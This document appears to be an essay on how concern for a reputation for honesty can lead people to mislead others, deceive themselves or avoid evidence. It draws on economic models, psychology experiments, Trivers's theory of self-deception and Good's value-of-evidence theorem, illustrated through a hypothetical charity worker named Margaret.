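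*Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences* found similarly odd behaviour in a game where people send messages that cost nothing. There, 74 per cent of participants told at least one lie that seemed to work against them, although about a third of participants told 70 per cent of these lies. As one of several possible explanations, the paper suggests that senders who expect to be taken for selfish liars might lie against their own interests to avoid that impression.

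The evidence that some people under-report very good results is fairly convincing, and the strongest evidence comes from the rigged game. It is still unknown how common this is when a job or a large sum of money is at stake.

### The mechanic who withholds a repair

The constant winners might have worried too much about a stranger's opinion, but people can have good reason to mislead others to protect a reputation for honesty, even if everyone thinks clearly. In the model in *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), a mechanic's concern to look good destroys all the value of his work to him and his customers.

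In this model, a mechanic serves a long series of customers, each of whom comes once. Half of the cars need a new engine and half need only a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. Customers know what repairs he has done before, but not whether the cars needed them. A bad mechanic replaces the engine every time. A good mechanic wants the same thing as his customer. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to each of them, the wrong one −3, and no repair 0.

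A bad mechanic does the right repair half the time, so hiring him is worth (1 − 3)/2 = −1 on average. Hiring a good mechanic who does the right repair is worth 1. If p is the chance that the mechanic is bad, a customer who hires him can expect

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

Customers therefore hire the mechanic only if the chance that he is bad is at most 50 per cent. Suppose that chance starts at 30 per cent. If he had only one customer, he would have no reputation to protect, so a good mechanic would do the right repair. The customer, not knowing which type he is, could then expect to gain 0.4 by hiring him.

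Each repair also affects what future customers think of the mechanic. A good mechanic who always does the right repair replaces half of the engines he sees, while a bad one replaces all of them, so every replacement doubles the odds that he is bad. Those odds start at 3 to 7 (a 30 per cent chance) and rise to 6 to 7 (46 per cent) after one replacement and 12 to 7 (63 per cent) after two. A single tune-up would prove that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does one.

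Suppose a good mechanic has just replaced an engine, and customers think there is a 46 per cent chance that he is bad. The next car also needs a new engine. If he replaces it, he and the customer each gain 1, but the chance rises to 63 per cent and nobody hires him again. If he does a tune-up instead, they each lose 3, but everyone then knows that he is good. He can do the right repair for every later customer and gain 1 each time.

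His choice depends on how much he cares about those later customers. If he values each of them at a fraction δ of the one before, all of them together are worth δ/(1 − δ) to him. He does better by withholding the engine if

−3 + δ/(1 − δ) > 1

which is true whenever δ is above 0.8. A mechanic with δ = 0.9, for instance, gets 6 from withholding the engine and 1 from replacing it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation in Markets*, gives the general formula for this threshold.

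The customer can also work out that a good mechanic in this position will do a tune-up whatever her car needs. He will be right only half the time, so hiring him is worth −1, the same as hiring a bad one. She could tolerate a good mechanic who withheld a needed engine in up to about 7 per cent of cases. But a mechanic who gains from doing it once will gain whenever the situation comes up. So she stays away, and the mechanic cannot use a tune-up to show he is good because he has no car to work on.

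A mechanic is therefore already out of business once customers think there is a 46 per cent chance that he is bad. He faces the same problem one step earlier, when they put the chance at 30 per cent. A single replacement would then end his career, so he is tempted to withhold an engine from his first customer. She foresees this too and doesn't hire him. A better starting reputation only adds steps to the argument. If customers initially put the chance at 5 per cent, it would take five replacements to raise it to 63 per cent, and the same reasoning would work back through all five.

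This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved himself good. Wolitzky explains that without this assumption customers may sometimes hire him, but the most a good mechanic can earn still shrinks towards nothing as he becomes more patient. So his concern for the future ruins him, though one would expect it to keep him honest.

### When the mechanic can stay in business

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, showed that this result depends on customers being free to stay away, because once they do, the mechanic can't show them anything more. It also requires that honest work sometimes looks bad, which the mechanic can't avoid because half of the cars need new engines.

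The problem disappears if later customers can see exactly which repairs the cars needed, because an honest mechanic then never looks like a bad one. Partial information does not solve it. Ely and colleagues consider a version in which future customers learn whether each car worked afterwards, but the mechanic's diagnosis is occasionally wrong. A good mechanic is still tempted to withhold necessary engine replacements.

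The honest mechanic may also be able to prove himself in a less harmful way, by visibly giving customers money when he replaces an engine. A bad mechanic in the model would never do this. The gift only works if it is large enough to make customers willing to hire him.

A third way to avoid the problem is to have enough mechanics who always do the right repair, whatever the consequences for themselves. With the numbers used here, customers will always hire a mechanic if they think there is at least an even chance that the mechanic is one of these. Fewer may be enough if bad mechanics are very rare. But when both kinds are rare, the mechanics who always do the right repair must outnumber the bad ones many times over.

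This last condition matters because the model's "good" mechanic wants cars to get the right repairs but doesn't object to misleading people in itself. He will falsely tell a customer that her car needs a tune-up if that helps enough later customers. A mechanic who valued honesty for its own sake might refuse, and would then be the kind who always tells the truth. The model shows how concern for reputation can lead well-meaning people to mislead others, but it is less clear that it would have this effect on scrupulous people.

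Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-term aims. A customer who expects to come back might keep hiring a suspected mechanic long enough to learn about him. But *(Bad) Reputation in Relational Contracting* models a continuing relationship with an expert and finds that the expert's concern for reputation can still become too strong, unless both sides settle into very inefficient behaviour.

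### The adviser who fears looking biased

Margaret is more like an adviser than a mechanic, since the board acts on what she tells it. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes a social scientist who advises a policy maker on affirmative action. She has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. She is not racist, and she and the policy maker want the same things. But a racist adviser would also recommend against it, so if she says what she thinks, he will think it more likely that she is racist.

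In Morris's model, the adviser cares only about good policy, now and in the future, and not about her reputation for its own sake. But if the policy maker comes to think that she is racist, he will discount her advice on other questions, where she could also have been useful. This gives her a reason to recommend affirmative action now, so that he will keep listening to her.

An adviser who opposes a policy can look more biased even when she turns out to be right. Suppose the policy maker thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that his adviser is unbiased. An unbiased adviser reads the evidence correctly three times out of four and reports it honestly, while a biased one always opposes the policy. If the adviser opposes it and is right, the chance that she is unbiased still falls, to about 64 per cent, because a biased adviser was even more likely to give that advice. If she is wrong, it falls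 to about 37 per cent. If she recommends the policy, the policy maker can be certain that she is unbiased, whether the advice turns out well or badly.

An unbiased adviser is also more tempted to shade her advice when more unbiased advisers do the same. If they nearly always recommend affirmative action, the policy maker learns little from the recommendation and barely changes his policy. A false recommendation then does less harm, so it is easier to justify. If future decisions matter enough compared with this one, the adviser's recommendation conveys no information at all, and even a social scientist who sincerely supports affirmative action cannot convince the policy maker that she does.

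The policy maker in the model understands why advisers say what they say and allows for it, so on average he neither overestimates nor underestimates the policy's value. But he doesn't learn what the adviser knows. A less sophisticated policy maker would also be misled, because he would take her recommendation at face value.

Morris limits the argument to information the adviser cannot prove, such as an expert's overall impression. If she could show the policy maker her evidence, or if her evidence were never wrong, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. Morris also leaves out payment for accurate advice and assumes that the policy maker cannot commit in advance to how he will use the advice. The adviser, like the good mechanic, does not value telling the truth for its own sake. An adviser who did could more easily distinguish herself from a biased one.

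The direction of the suspected bias matters too. If the policy maker thinks advisers are equally likely to be biased for or against a policy, then in the simplest version of the model no answer is safer for an honest adviser's reputation, and she can tell the truth. With a wider range of possible answers, Morris expects advisers to cluster in the middle. Chen and Ishida (2015), in *Careerist experts and political incorrectness*, show that concern for reputation can even lead unbiased experts to take an unpopular position deliberately, so outspokenness doesn't prove sincerity either.

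An adviser will also tell the truth if the current decision is important enough compared with later ones, so distortion is most likely over matters that seem minor at the time. Morris found that a longer relationship doesn't always make advice more honest, because an adviser who expects to be consulted for years has more to gain from building a good reputation early.

Margaret's board may suspect that staff overrate the programmes they work on. If so, good news from her makes her look a little more biased, even if it is true. When she finds that a programme has done very well, she might play it down so that the board will still trust her when she has to warn it about something serious. That would be a sensible reason, and she could easily think of it as honest, but the board might close a good programme because she understated its results.

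### Do people behave like the mechanic?

Soraperra and colleagues tested the mechanic's temptation with 176 people in Amsterdam, half playing sellers and half playing buyers. Each buyer had an imaginary product that needed a minor repair five times out of six and a major repair otherwise. Only the seller knew which repair it needed. A major repair always earned the seller one point more than a minor one, and the buyer got 10 points for the right repair and 5 for the wrong one. A seller who withheld a needed major repair therefore left both of them with fewer points, at least at first.

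The conditions differed in what the seller had at stake. In one, nobody knew who the sellers were. In another, sellers sat next to their buyers and handed over a card showing the repair they had chosen. In a stronger version, buyers rated each seller out of 10, and at the end sellers stood up one by one while the experimenters announced how often each had chosen major repairs. The last condition had no ratings or announcements, but the buyer could divide 15 extra points between the two of them.

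| Condition | Sellers gave a minor repair when it was the right one | Sellers withheld a major repair when it was needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | 37% | 5% |
| Buyer knew who the seller was | 49% | 4% |
| Buyer rated the seller, with a public announcement | 70% | 10% |
| Buyer could give the seller points | 83% | 34% |

Sellers were right to think that major repairs looked bad. Buyers rated a seller about 5 points lower after a major repair, and gave about 1.9 fewer of the extra points. Their suspicion was reasonable, since more than half of the major repairs they received were unnecessary, but they also suspected sellers who had done the right thing.

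When buyers could share points, sellers withheld about a third of the needed major repairs. About half of the sellers never did so, and 17 per cent did it every time they had the chance. Even among sellers who had always chosen the right repair when anonymous, the rate was 25 per cent, so it was not only people who were selfish to begin with. Giving up one point to gain nearly two was also profitable, so it is difficult to say how much sellers cared about looking honest and how much about the money.

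When only the buyer's opinion was at stake, the increase from 5 to 10 per cent could have been due to chance. This seems to conflict with the rigged game, in which students under-reported to protect their image and got nothing tangible in return. One difference is that those students hurt only themselves, while a seller who withheld a repair made somebody else lose five points. Soraperra and colleagues suggest that people may care about their image without being willing to hurt others for it.

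The harm must also be weighed against the good that reputation did in the same experiment. Because major repairs were seldom needed, buyers who could reward sellers would have received the right repair about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent when sellers were anonymous.

Grosskopf and Sarin (2010), in *Is Reputation Good or Bad?*, came closer to Ely and Välimäki's set-up, with one player who stayed in the game and others who came and went. They varied whether newcomers could see the first player's past choices. Reputation was seldom harmful, and when it conflicted with concern for other people, that concern had the stronger effect. The benefits of reputation were also weaker than theory predicts. Morris's argument has found more support in experiments. Soraperra and colleagues describe an experiment by Chung and Harbaugh (2017) in which even unbiased experts lied when listeners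 were unsure whether the experts were biased.

The models therefore seem right about the temptation, but they overstate how many people give in to it. People often care more about their current customer than the models assume, and some may also dislike lying.

All of these people know what they are doing. The constant winner has seen her score before she reports a lower one. Soraperra's sellers had to state in advance which repair they would choose if the buyer needed a major one, so any seller who withheld the major repair had explicitly decided to. The mechanic and the adviser had to know the truth to do their calculations. If Margaret writes 85 per cent with the real figure in front of her, she is insincere and could admit it if asked. Showing that people also come to believe the claims that make them look honest would require separate evidence.

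## Why does self-deception slip past the checks that catch lies?

If Margaret writes "about 85 per cent" with the real figure in front of her, she must remember which number she gave, stay calm when a colleague asks about it, and live with knowing that she made it up. If she came to believe the number, she would have none of these problems. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers has argued since the 1970s that this is why people deceive themselves.

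### Trivers's theory

Trivers starts from the idea that when deceiving others is useful, so is detecting deception. As people get better at detecting it, liars need better ways to hide it. *Lies We Tell Ourselves* (2012), Michael Shermer's Scientific American article about Trivers's book *The Folly of Fools*, describes the signs that Trivers thinks give liars away. Liars are nervous because they may suffer if they are caught, and trying to suppress their nervousness can make them seem rehearsed. They also have to think hard, because they must invent a plausible story, tell it well and remember it afterwards. This mental effort appears to matter most, and it can make people pause for longer, gesture less and speak in a higher voice.

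A person who believes her own story has much less to hide, because she thinks she is telling the truth. She also has no reason to feel guilty. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) argue in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others this way. They add that it spares people the effort of lying and can reduce their punishment if they are caught, presumably because others forgive honest mistakes more readily. They also argue that people who overrate themselves gain socially by showing more confidence than they should.

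None of this requires a plan. Shermer thinks psychics and cult leaders probably start by knowingly deceiving people a little, for what they consider a good cause. Their followers reward them with enthusiasm, and in time they may come to believe they really can read minds. Margaret could similarly come to believe in her own frankness if her colleagues kept thanking her for it.

### How people come to believe what suits them

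It is less clear how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived. If Margaret knew that her report was misleading and tried to convince herself otherwise, she would apparently fail unless she forgot about the plan. Some philosophers reply that people occasionally do forget. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an official who destroys records of her illegal conduct and writes false diary entries. A year later, she has forgotten doing this, and when investigators arrive, she reads the diary and sincerely believes she was not involved.

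Most cases are less elaborate. Von Hippel and Trivers suppose that some of what a person remembers or feels stays unconscious, so it never becomes part of the beliefs she expresses. The philosopher Alfred Mele, as the encyclopedia describes his account, assumes even less. He thinks a self-deceiver may never know the truth or intend to hide it from herself, as long as her desires bias how she treats the evidence.

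One way to do this is to stop looking as soon as the evidence seems favourable. Von Hippel and Trivers cite a 1992 study by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which people tested their own saliva with a strip of paper that never changed colour. Those who thought an unchanged strip meant an enzyme deficiency waited longer for a change, and were more likely to retest, than those who thought it meant they were healthy. Margaret would be doing something similar if she reread her report only until she found the footnote that defines the 70 per cent.

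People can also judge unwelcome evidence more harshly. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies to read, and each side rated the study that supported its view more highly. Similarly, Margaret might decide that the donors who misunderstood her had read carelessly, and that the ones who didn't complain had understood.

Memory can contribute to self-deception later. Robert Croyle and colleagues found in 2006 that people who had taken cholesterol tests tended to remember their results as better than they were. While writing, Margaret may have wondered whether donors would think the figure covered everyone who enrolled. Six months later, she may remember only that she added a footnote.

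A good account also has to explain why people are biased about some questions and not others, even when they have strong wishes about both. Mele argues that this depends on which mistake would be worse for them. In the encyclopedia's example, Josh loves a particular chocolate and would hate to believe wrongly that its makers use exploited farmers, so he accepts weak evidence that they don't. If Margaret would much rather clear herself wrongly than condemn herself wrongly, she will need less evidence to believe she is innocent than to believe she is guilty. Someone in her position who was terrified of publishing another misleading figure might do the opposite.

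### How well do people catch lies?

Trivers's theory depends on how often people catch ordinary lies, because a liar whom nobody catches gains little by believing her own lies. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged whether 4,435 others were lying. The judges, who had no equipment or training and did not know the speakers, were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

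The judges recognized 47 per cent of the lies, but they also mistook 39 per cent of the true statements for lies. Lying therefore raised a speaker's chance of being judged a liar by only 8 percentage points. If a self-deceived speaker comes across exactly like a truthful one, believing her own falsehood lowers that chance by only the same 8 points, at least with strangers who have only her words and manner to go on.

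Strangers do badly partly because lying barely shows. An earlier review, led by DePaulo in 2003, examined 158 possible signs of lying and found that most had no detectable connection with it and the rest were generally only weakly related. Bond and DePaulo also found that people look more deceptive when they are motivated to be believed. They suspect that someone who dwells on her own credibility can look like a stereotypical liar even when she is telling the truth. This complicates Trivers's argument, because a self-deceived Margaret would still badly want the board to believe her.

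In most of these experiments half of the statements are lies, which is probably a much higher share than in ordinary life. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's results with this even split in mind. The share of lies strongly affects how often an accusation is right. If only one statement in ten were a lie, judges with the same success rates would be right just 12 per cent of the time when they called someone a liar, so a sensible listener who relied on manner alone would hardly ever accuse anyone.

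### Is there enough pressure to self-deceive?

In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies lie detection, objected that von Hippel and Trivers had offered no evidence for their theory's claim that people are good at detecting lies, and that existing research contradicts it. He also pointed out that people who believe their own stories are not lying, so it is odd to say that self-deception makes them effective liars. That seems right about the word "lying", but such people may still be dishonest in some other way.

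Von Hippel and Trivers reply that experiments underestimate how well people detect lies in everyday life. In most experiments, the speakers are strangers with little to lose, and the judges cannot question them. Bond and DePaulo left out every study in which the judges already knew the speakers, so their 54 per cent does not show how often Margaret's colleagues would notice something wrong. People who know each other may do better, but the couples whom Le and colleagues filmed provide little evidence of this, since the partners' ratings of honesty were only weakly related to those of outside coders.

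The reply also creates a difficulty. If familiarity helps people see through a lie, Margaret should be the person best able to see through her own, since she chose the wording. The theory requires listeners who are good enough at spotting lies to make lying risky, and a speaker who misses the signs in herself that those listeners would notice.

On Mele's account, Margaret never tells herself a lie, so she has none to catch. She just stops reading at the footnote. This is probably the best answer available, but it weakens the case for Trivers's theory in another way. If people can form false beliefs just by handling evidence in a biased way, they might do so for comfort, and any gain in persuasiveness might be a by-product. Shermer argues instead that in small bands of hunter-gatherers, where everyone knew everyone else, people would have exposed anyone who only pretended to be good, so a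 person actually had to be good and believe in it.

People may fear being caught lying more than they need to. In *Why Don't People Lie More?*, students at the University of California, San Diego, recorded 200 short videos about news events, each student making one true video and one false one. They earned more if viewers believed them. The students expected viewers to believe 67 per cent of the true videos and 51 per cent of the false ones, but viewers were little better than chance at telling them apart. Even an exaggerated fear of looking like a liar gives someone a reason to prefer falsehoods that don't feel like lies. That could help explain Margaret's behaviour today, but it doesn't support the evolutionary argument, which requires detection to have been a real danger.

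In *Get thee to a laboratory* (2011), the psychologist David Dunning found the theory plausible but thought it needed testing. He also offered a rival explanation, that people deceive others better by not caring about the truth. A salesman who has never wondered whether a car is sound has no knowledge to conceal and has not had to fool himself.

### Do people who fool themselves persuade better?

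Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and self-deception*, tested the theory with 288 people in Munich, who took an intelligence test in anonymous groups of four. The researchers told half of them that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, playing employers, that they had done well. Before the meetings, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of their group.

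People who expected to persuade others put their chance at 62.0 per cent on average, compared with 57.8 per cent for the rest. That difference is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if one very pessimistic person is removed from the comparison group. But Schwardmann and van der Weele repeated this part of the experiment with 400 new participants and found a larger gap, 60.8 per cent compared with 54.4.

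Participants had a reason to state what they believed, because an accurate estimate gave them a better chance of winning €3. But someone who thought that her chance was 58 per cent and wrote 62 would lose only about a quarter of a cent on average, so the payment alone cannot show that people believed their estimates. Stronger evidence is that they had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The instructions stressed that no other participant would ever see the estimates, and the researchers looked for signs that people were trying to appear consistent to the experimenter and found none. This is also weak evidence against Dunning's alternative, since a person who didn't care how she had done would have no reason to think better of her score.

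The next stage of the experiment tested whether confidence persuades. Each would-be persuader saw a ball whose colour correctly indicated her performance three times out of four, so some people became more or less confident purely by luck. She then sat opposite four employers in turn and told each, in one sentence, how likely she thought it was that she had finished in the top two. The employers made their own estimates of that chance and could earn money by judging well. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 points. The effect was still 0.29 when the researchers allowed for the number she had stated, so her manner seems to have helped as well as her words.

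These results fit Trivers's theory, but the effects are small. Expecting to persuade someone raised people's confidence by about 4 points in one experiment and 6 in the other, which at this rate would add only 1 or 2 points to an employer's estimate. The experiment also tested the two halves of the theory separately. The extra confidence that impressed employers came by chance from a misleading coloured ball, not from people's own motives. It is reasonable to suppose that confidence from self-deception works in the same way, but the experiment did not show it.

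In a third of the sessions, employers first took a three-minute lesson in spotting lies. These sessions could have been especially informative, because Trivers's theory implies that real belief should be most useful against a wary audience. But by chance, very few of the persuaders in them received misleading feedback, so the researchers could hardly separate confidence from ability. Taken at face value, the results went against the theory, as the trained employers seemed to recognize able people and ignore confidence. Schwardmann and van der Weele report these results only for completeness.

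*Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion* (Smith, Trivers and von Hippel, 2017) looked more closely at how people arrive at a convenient belief. The researchers paid participants to watch videos about a man called Mark and then write essays that made him sound either likeable or unlikeable. They also varied whether the flattering or the unflattering videos came first. According to Scientific American's *Living a Lie*, people paid to praise Mark stopped watching sooner if they saw the flattering videos first. They then thought better of him, and other participants found their essays more convincing. Likewise, people paid to criticize him stopped sooner if they saw the unflattering videos first, then thought worse of him and wrote more convincing essays.

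This is good evidence that people stop looking when they have seen what they need, and that their own opinions change as a result. It is weaker evidence for Trivers's explanation of why this helps them persuade others, because the readers saw only an essay and could not have noticed a nervous face or a strained voice. The essays may have been more convincing because their writers had seen less conflicting evidence. A lawyer who reads only her own side's documents might gain the same advantage without believing them.

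In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants were more likely to overestimate their performance when they expected to have to persuade others of it. When they could gather information about how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to bring them better news. Their increased confidence then made them more persuasive.

The experiments therefore consistently show that the prospect of persuading someone can change what people privately believe. But those beliefs were about test scores and a stranger's character, while Margaret's is about whether she misled people who trusted her. She has more at stake than €15, which should increase the pressure to think well of herself. But she also has to explain away a colleague's complaint, which the Munich participants did not, and that could make the belief harder to sustain.

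### When does fooling oneself pay?

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much can depend on detection. Suppose that a falsehood gains Margaret 10, that she loses 40 if people catch it, and that telling the truth brings her 0. People catch half of her deliberate lies but only a tenth of the falsehoods she believes. On average, a deliberate lie then brings her

10 − 0.5 × 40 = −10

and a falsehood that she believes brings her

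10 − 0.1 × 40 = +6

In this example, a speaker would do better to tell the truth than to lie, but better still to deceive herself. Self-deception has the advantage over lying because people are 40 percentage points less likely to catch a falsehood she believes than a lie. It stops being worthwhile once people catch more than 25 per cent of the falsehoods she believes, because at that rate her expected loss equals her gain.

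The charity might try to solve the problem by punishing misleading reports more severely. The table shows how this would affect Margaret's average result, including if self-deception became harder to catch.

| Cost if people catch the falsehood | Deliberate lie, caught 50% of the time | Self-deception, caught 10% of the time | Self-deception, caught 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10 | +6 | +8 |
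| 80 | −30 | +2 | +6 |
| 120 | −50 | −2 | +4 |

With detection rates of 50 and 10 per cent, any penalty between 20 and 100 makes deliberate lying unprofitable on average but leaves self-deception profitable. A penalty above 100 deters both if nothing else changes. But a heavier penalty would also give Margaret more reason to overlook a slant in her own work, and her colleagues might hesitate longer before raising a doubt about it, since the accusation could end her career. If these reactions halved the detection rate for self-deception, from 10 to 5 per cent, then doubling the penalty from 40 to 80 would leave her expected gain at +6, the same as before. A heavier penalty reduces the temptation only if it rises by a larger factor than the detection rate falls.

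People may also punish the two kinds of falsehood differently. If Margaret loses only 20 when her colleagues think she made an honest mistake, as von Hippel and Trivers would expect, a falsehood she believes brings her +8. Such falsehoods continue to benefit her until people catch half of them, the rate at which they catch her deliberate lies. So self-deception can be worthwhile even without a detection lag, as long as people are more lenient towards it.

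The results are quite different with the detection rates that Bond and DePaulo found. Strangers would suspect 39 per cent of Margaret's true statements, and she would lose 40 each time, so telling the truth would bring her −15.6 on average. A deliberate lie would bring her −8.8, and a falsehood she believed would bring −5.6 if it looked just like the truth. Lying would therefore leave her 6.8 better off than honesty, and believing the lie would add only another 3.2. As Vrij objects, an audience like that gives people more reason to lie than to fool themselves.

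Margaret's colleagues can judge her honesty by more than her manner. They can ask her how she chose the wording, or come across an old email in which she worried that donors would misread it. Evidence of what she knew exposes a liar, but it may not exist if she never let herself think about the problem. The enrolment records still show what happened to the trainees, whatever Margaret believed.

### A promise to report one's true opinion

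Katja Grace's argument about Errol's art, in *Know thyself vs. know one another*, shows how a sincere commitment to honesty could push someone toward self-deception. If a woman has promised to tell Errol what she thinks of his paintings, the promise makes it harder for her to lie to him but no harder to decide that she likes them.

Grace accepts that self-knowledge can also make a person less candid, since a woman who discovers that she dislikes the paintings may then be less willing to say so. Grace considers this a smaller problem. If the woman is wrong about her own opinion, she will mislead Errol about it anyway, so her ignorance does not help him.

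The Munich experiment offers some support for Grace's assumption that people cannot fully control how deluded they are. Participants who could win money for an accurate estimate still overrated themselves when they expected to have to persuade others. But they may not have tried very hard to be accurate, since exaggerating cost them little. They were also judging a test score, and someone may know whether she likes a painting more directly than she knows how well she did on a test. Still, a friend's painting could produce mixed feelings that are easy to describe in more than one way, which is the kind of case Grace has in mind.

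Grace also assumed that the unconscious processes behind this respond to incentives. In experiments by Schwardmann and van der Weele and by Soldà and colleagues, people's private beliefs changed when they had something to gain from persuading others. It is less certain that an unconscious process was pursuing a goal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some psychologists believe that people can pursue goals flexibly without being aware of them, but that research is controversial, and some philosophers doubt that it applies to self-deception. Grace's argument may not depend on unconscious goals. If Mele is right, the woman's fear of having to say something hurtful could bias how she looks at the paintings without any hidden part of her planning it.

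So neither assumption has failed, but the support for both is indirect. A closer test would show people a friend's paintings and tell half of them beforehand that they must give the friend their true opinion. The experimenter could ask both groups in private what they thought, but the instruction might change their honest answer. The experimenter could therefore also let them anonymously choose a picture to take home, and see whether those told beforehand praised the friend's work more but chose it no more often.

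Trivers's theory raises a problem for the other half of Grace's argument, that a person prepared to lie to Errol would at least be free to discover what she thinks of his work. If Errol might notice that she is lying, she too has a reason to talk herself into liking it. She is free only if she lies well or if Errol is as easily fooled as the judges in Bond and DePaulo's experiments.

She could also promise never to say anything false to Errol and still keep some opinions to herself, an option Grace's argument leaves out. He might draw his own conclusions if she declined to answer, but she would feel less pressure to like the paintings. Grace's argument is strongest against a promise to disclose everything, which most people who value honesty have not made.

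### How it feels from the inside

Bond and DePaulo think that managing other people's impressions usually feels no different from telling them the truth, which makes all of this harder to resist. They argue that people apply a double standard to deception. People imagine others who deceive as tormented liars with bad motives, but rarely think of their own deception as lying, because it resembles the exaggerations and omissions that everyone considers a normal part of social life. So Margaret could ask herself whether she had lied, find no sign of the tormented liar she imagines, and sincerely answer no.

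She may want that answer for her own sake. In *Protesting too much* (2011), a commentary on von Hippel and Trivers, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest that people may deceive themselves because they wish to see themselves as moral. What someone says about herself can then be partly an attempt to convince herself that she has a certain quality. If she succeeds, and others admire that quality, she can deceive them without guilt as a side benefit. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested for a wish to avoid guilt in their follow-up experiment and found no evidence of it, though few people would feel very guilty about overstating a test score to win €15. Someone who has built her life around being truthful would presumably mind much more.

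Suppose the director hears that Margaret deliberately inflated her figure, and Margaret spends the afternoon writing a careful email to explain that she didn't. She may believe every word, and if the director has the wrong idea about her, she is right to correct him. An honest person would also want to set the record straight, so Margaret cannot tell from that desire alone whether she is acting out of honesty or concern for her reputation.

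She could learn more by looking at which mistakes she bothers to correct. The director wrongly thinks she inflated the figure, and several donors wrongly think it covers everyone who enrolled. By the end of the afternoon, she has written to correct the director but not the donors.

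## Why would someone who values honesty refuse to look at evidence about themselves?

Margaret still has not opened the enrolment records for her first report. They would show her how much the donors' misunderstanding matters. If few trainees dropped out of the course, close to 70 per cent of everyone who enrolled will have found work anyway. If many dropped out, the report seriously misled people. The records are in a cabinet down the corridor, and a standard result in decision theory implies that she should read them.

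### When free information has a price

The statistician I. J. Good published a proof in 1967 that an agent with coherent beliefs and preferences always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, as Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Frank Ramsey had anticipated him in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson had published an early version of the argument in 1931.

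The argument is short. Suppose that Margaret cares only about the donors, and can either send them a correction or leave the report alone. A correction is worth 10 if the report seriously misled them. If it didn't, a correction costs 4, because it confuses people for nothing. Leaving the report alone counts as 0. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the report misled them, sending a correction without checking is worth

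0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.2

so she should leave the report alone. If she reads the records first, she can send a correction only when the donors need one, which is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. Reading them cannot leave her worse off on average, because whatever she finds, she can still do what she would have done without looking. In symbols, where a is an action and e is something she might find,

Σ P(e) max EU(a | e) ≥ max EU(a)

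The left side is the expected value of choosing the best action after seeing the evidence, and the right side is the value of the best action she could choose without seeing it.

The records may have gaps, but that doesn't justify Margaret's refusal to look. Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that makes a person more or less sure of something without settling it. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem itself may be false. In their view, the right advice is to make your act depend on the answer to a question, and looking first is rational only when it is a way to do that. Looking would be a way for Margaret to do that, since she would send a correction only if the records were bad.

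The theorem assumes that learning itself has no drawbacks. Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* describes the traditional view that apparent exceptions to Good's principle always involve a hidden drawback to learning. Margaret faces one because Good's proof relies on her being able to carry on as if she had never looked, and she can't do that if she refuses to conceal what she knows.

Suppose that admitting to a seriously misleading report would cost Margaret 30 in embarrassment and lost trust, and that if she doesn't look, other people will discover the problem 10 per cent of the time. Being found out also costs 30. Leave aside the benefit to the donors for now. If she would admit whatever she found, looking has an expected cost of

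0.2 × 30 = 6

and not looking has an expected cost of

0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 0.6

She is therefore 5.4 better off leaving the cabinet closed. Including the donors in the calculation doesn't change this unless she cares about them a good deal. If she gives their benefit of 10 the same weight as her own losses, an admission still leaves a net loss of 20. She would want to look only if she gave their benefit more than three times that weight.

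Her scruples are part of the problem. Suppose she could also find out the truth and keep quiet, with a guilty conscience. She would still face the 10 per cent risk of exposure, an expected loss of 3, so she would keep quiet as long as her guilt counted for less than 27.

| Cost to her conscience of knowingly keeping quiet | What she does if the records are bad | Expected cost of looking | Expected cost of not looking |
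|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps quiet | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | Keeps quiet | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 20 | Keeps quiet | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 40 | Admits it | 6.0 | 0.6 |

Someone with no conscience loses nothing by looking at the evidence. The more Margaret objects to knowingly concealing something, the more she has to lose by looking, up to the point where she would confess. Katja Grace has a similar worry that a promise of candour discourages self-knowledge, though her example involves feelings about a painting rather than facts about a report.

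The table assumes that Margaret feels bad only about concealing what she knows. If she also felt bad about avoiding the records, and this made her worse off by more than 5.4, she would read them. In Williams's terms, she needs a conscience about accuracy as well as sincerity.

It also leaves out the relief of being cleared, which is the likelier result. If that relief is worth more than about 6.75 to her, she should look, because an 80 per cent chance of it outweighs the 5.4. If she were nearly certain that her work was straightforward, with only a 5 per cent chance of bad news, relief worth 1.5 would be enough. So valuing honesty makes people avoid evidence when they suspect something is wrong, expect to have to own up to it, and do not feel bound to find out.

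### Protecting a belief about one's own character

Margaret avoids the records because an admission would damage her standing. But people also avoid information when nobody else would know what they learned. Economists explain this with models in which people care what they believe about themselves. *Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) reviews this research, much of which builds on models that Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have published since 2002.

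In these models, a person can't observe her own character directly. She infers it from what she does and what happens to her, much as an outsider would, and she wants to reach a favourable conclusion. Believing she is honest may be pleasant in itself. A good opinion of herself can also help her persevere or, as Trivers argued, convince other people.

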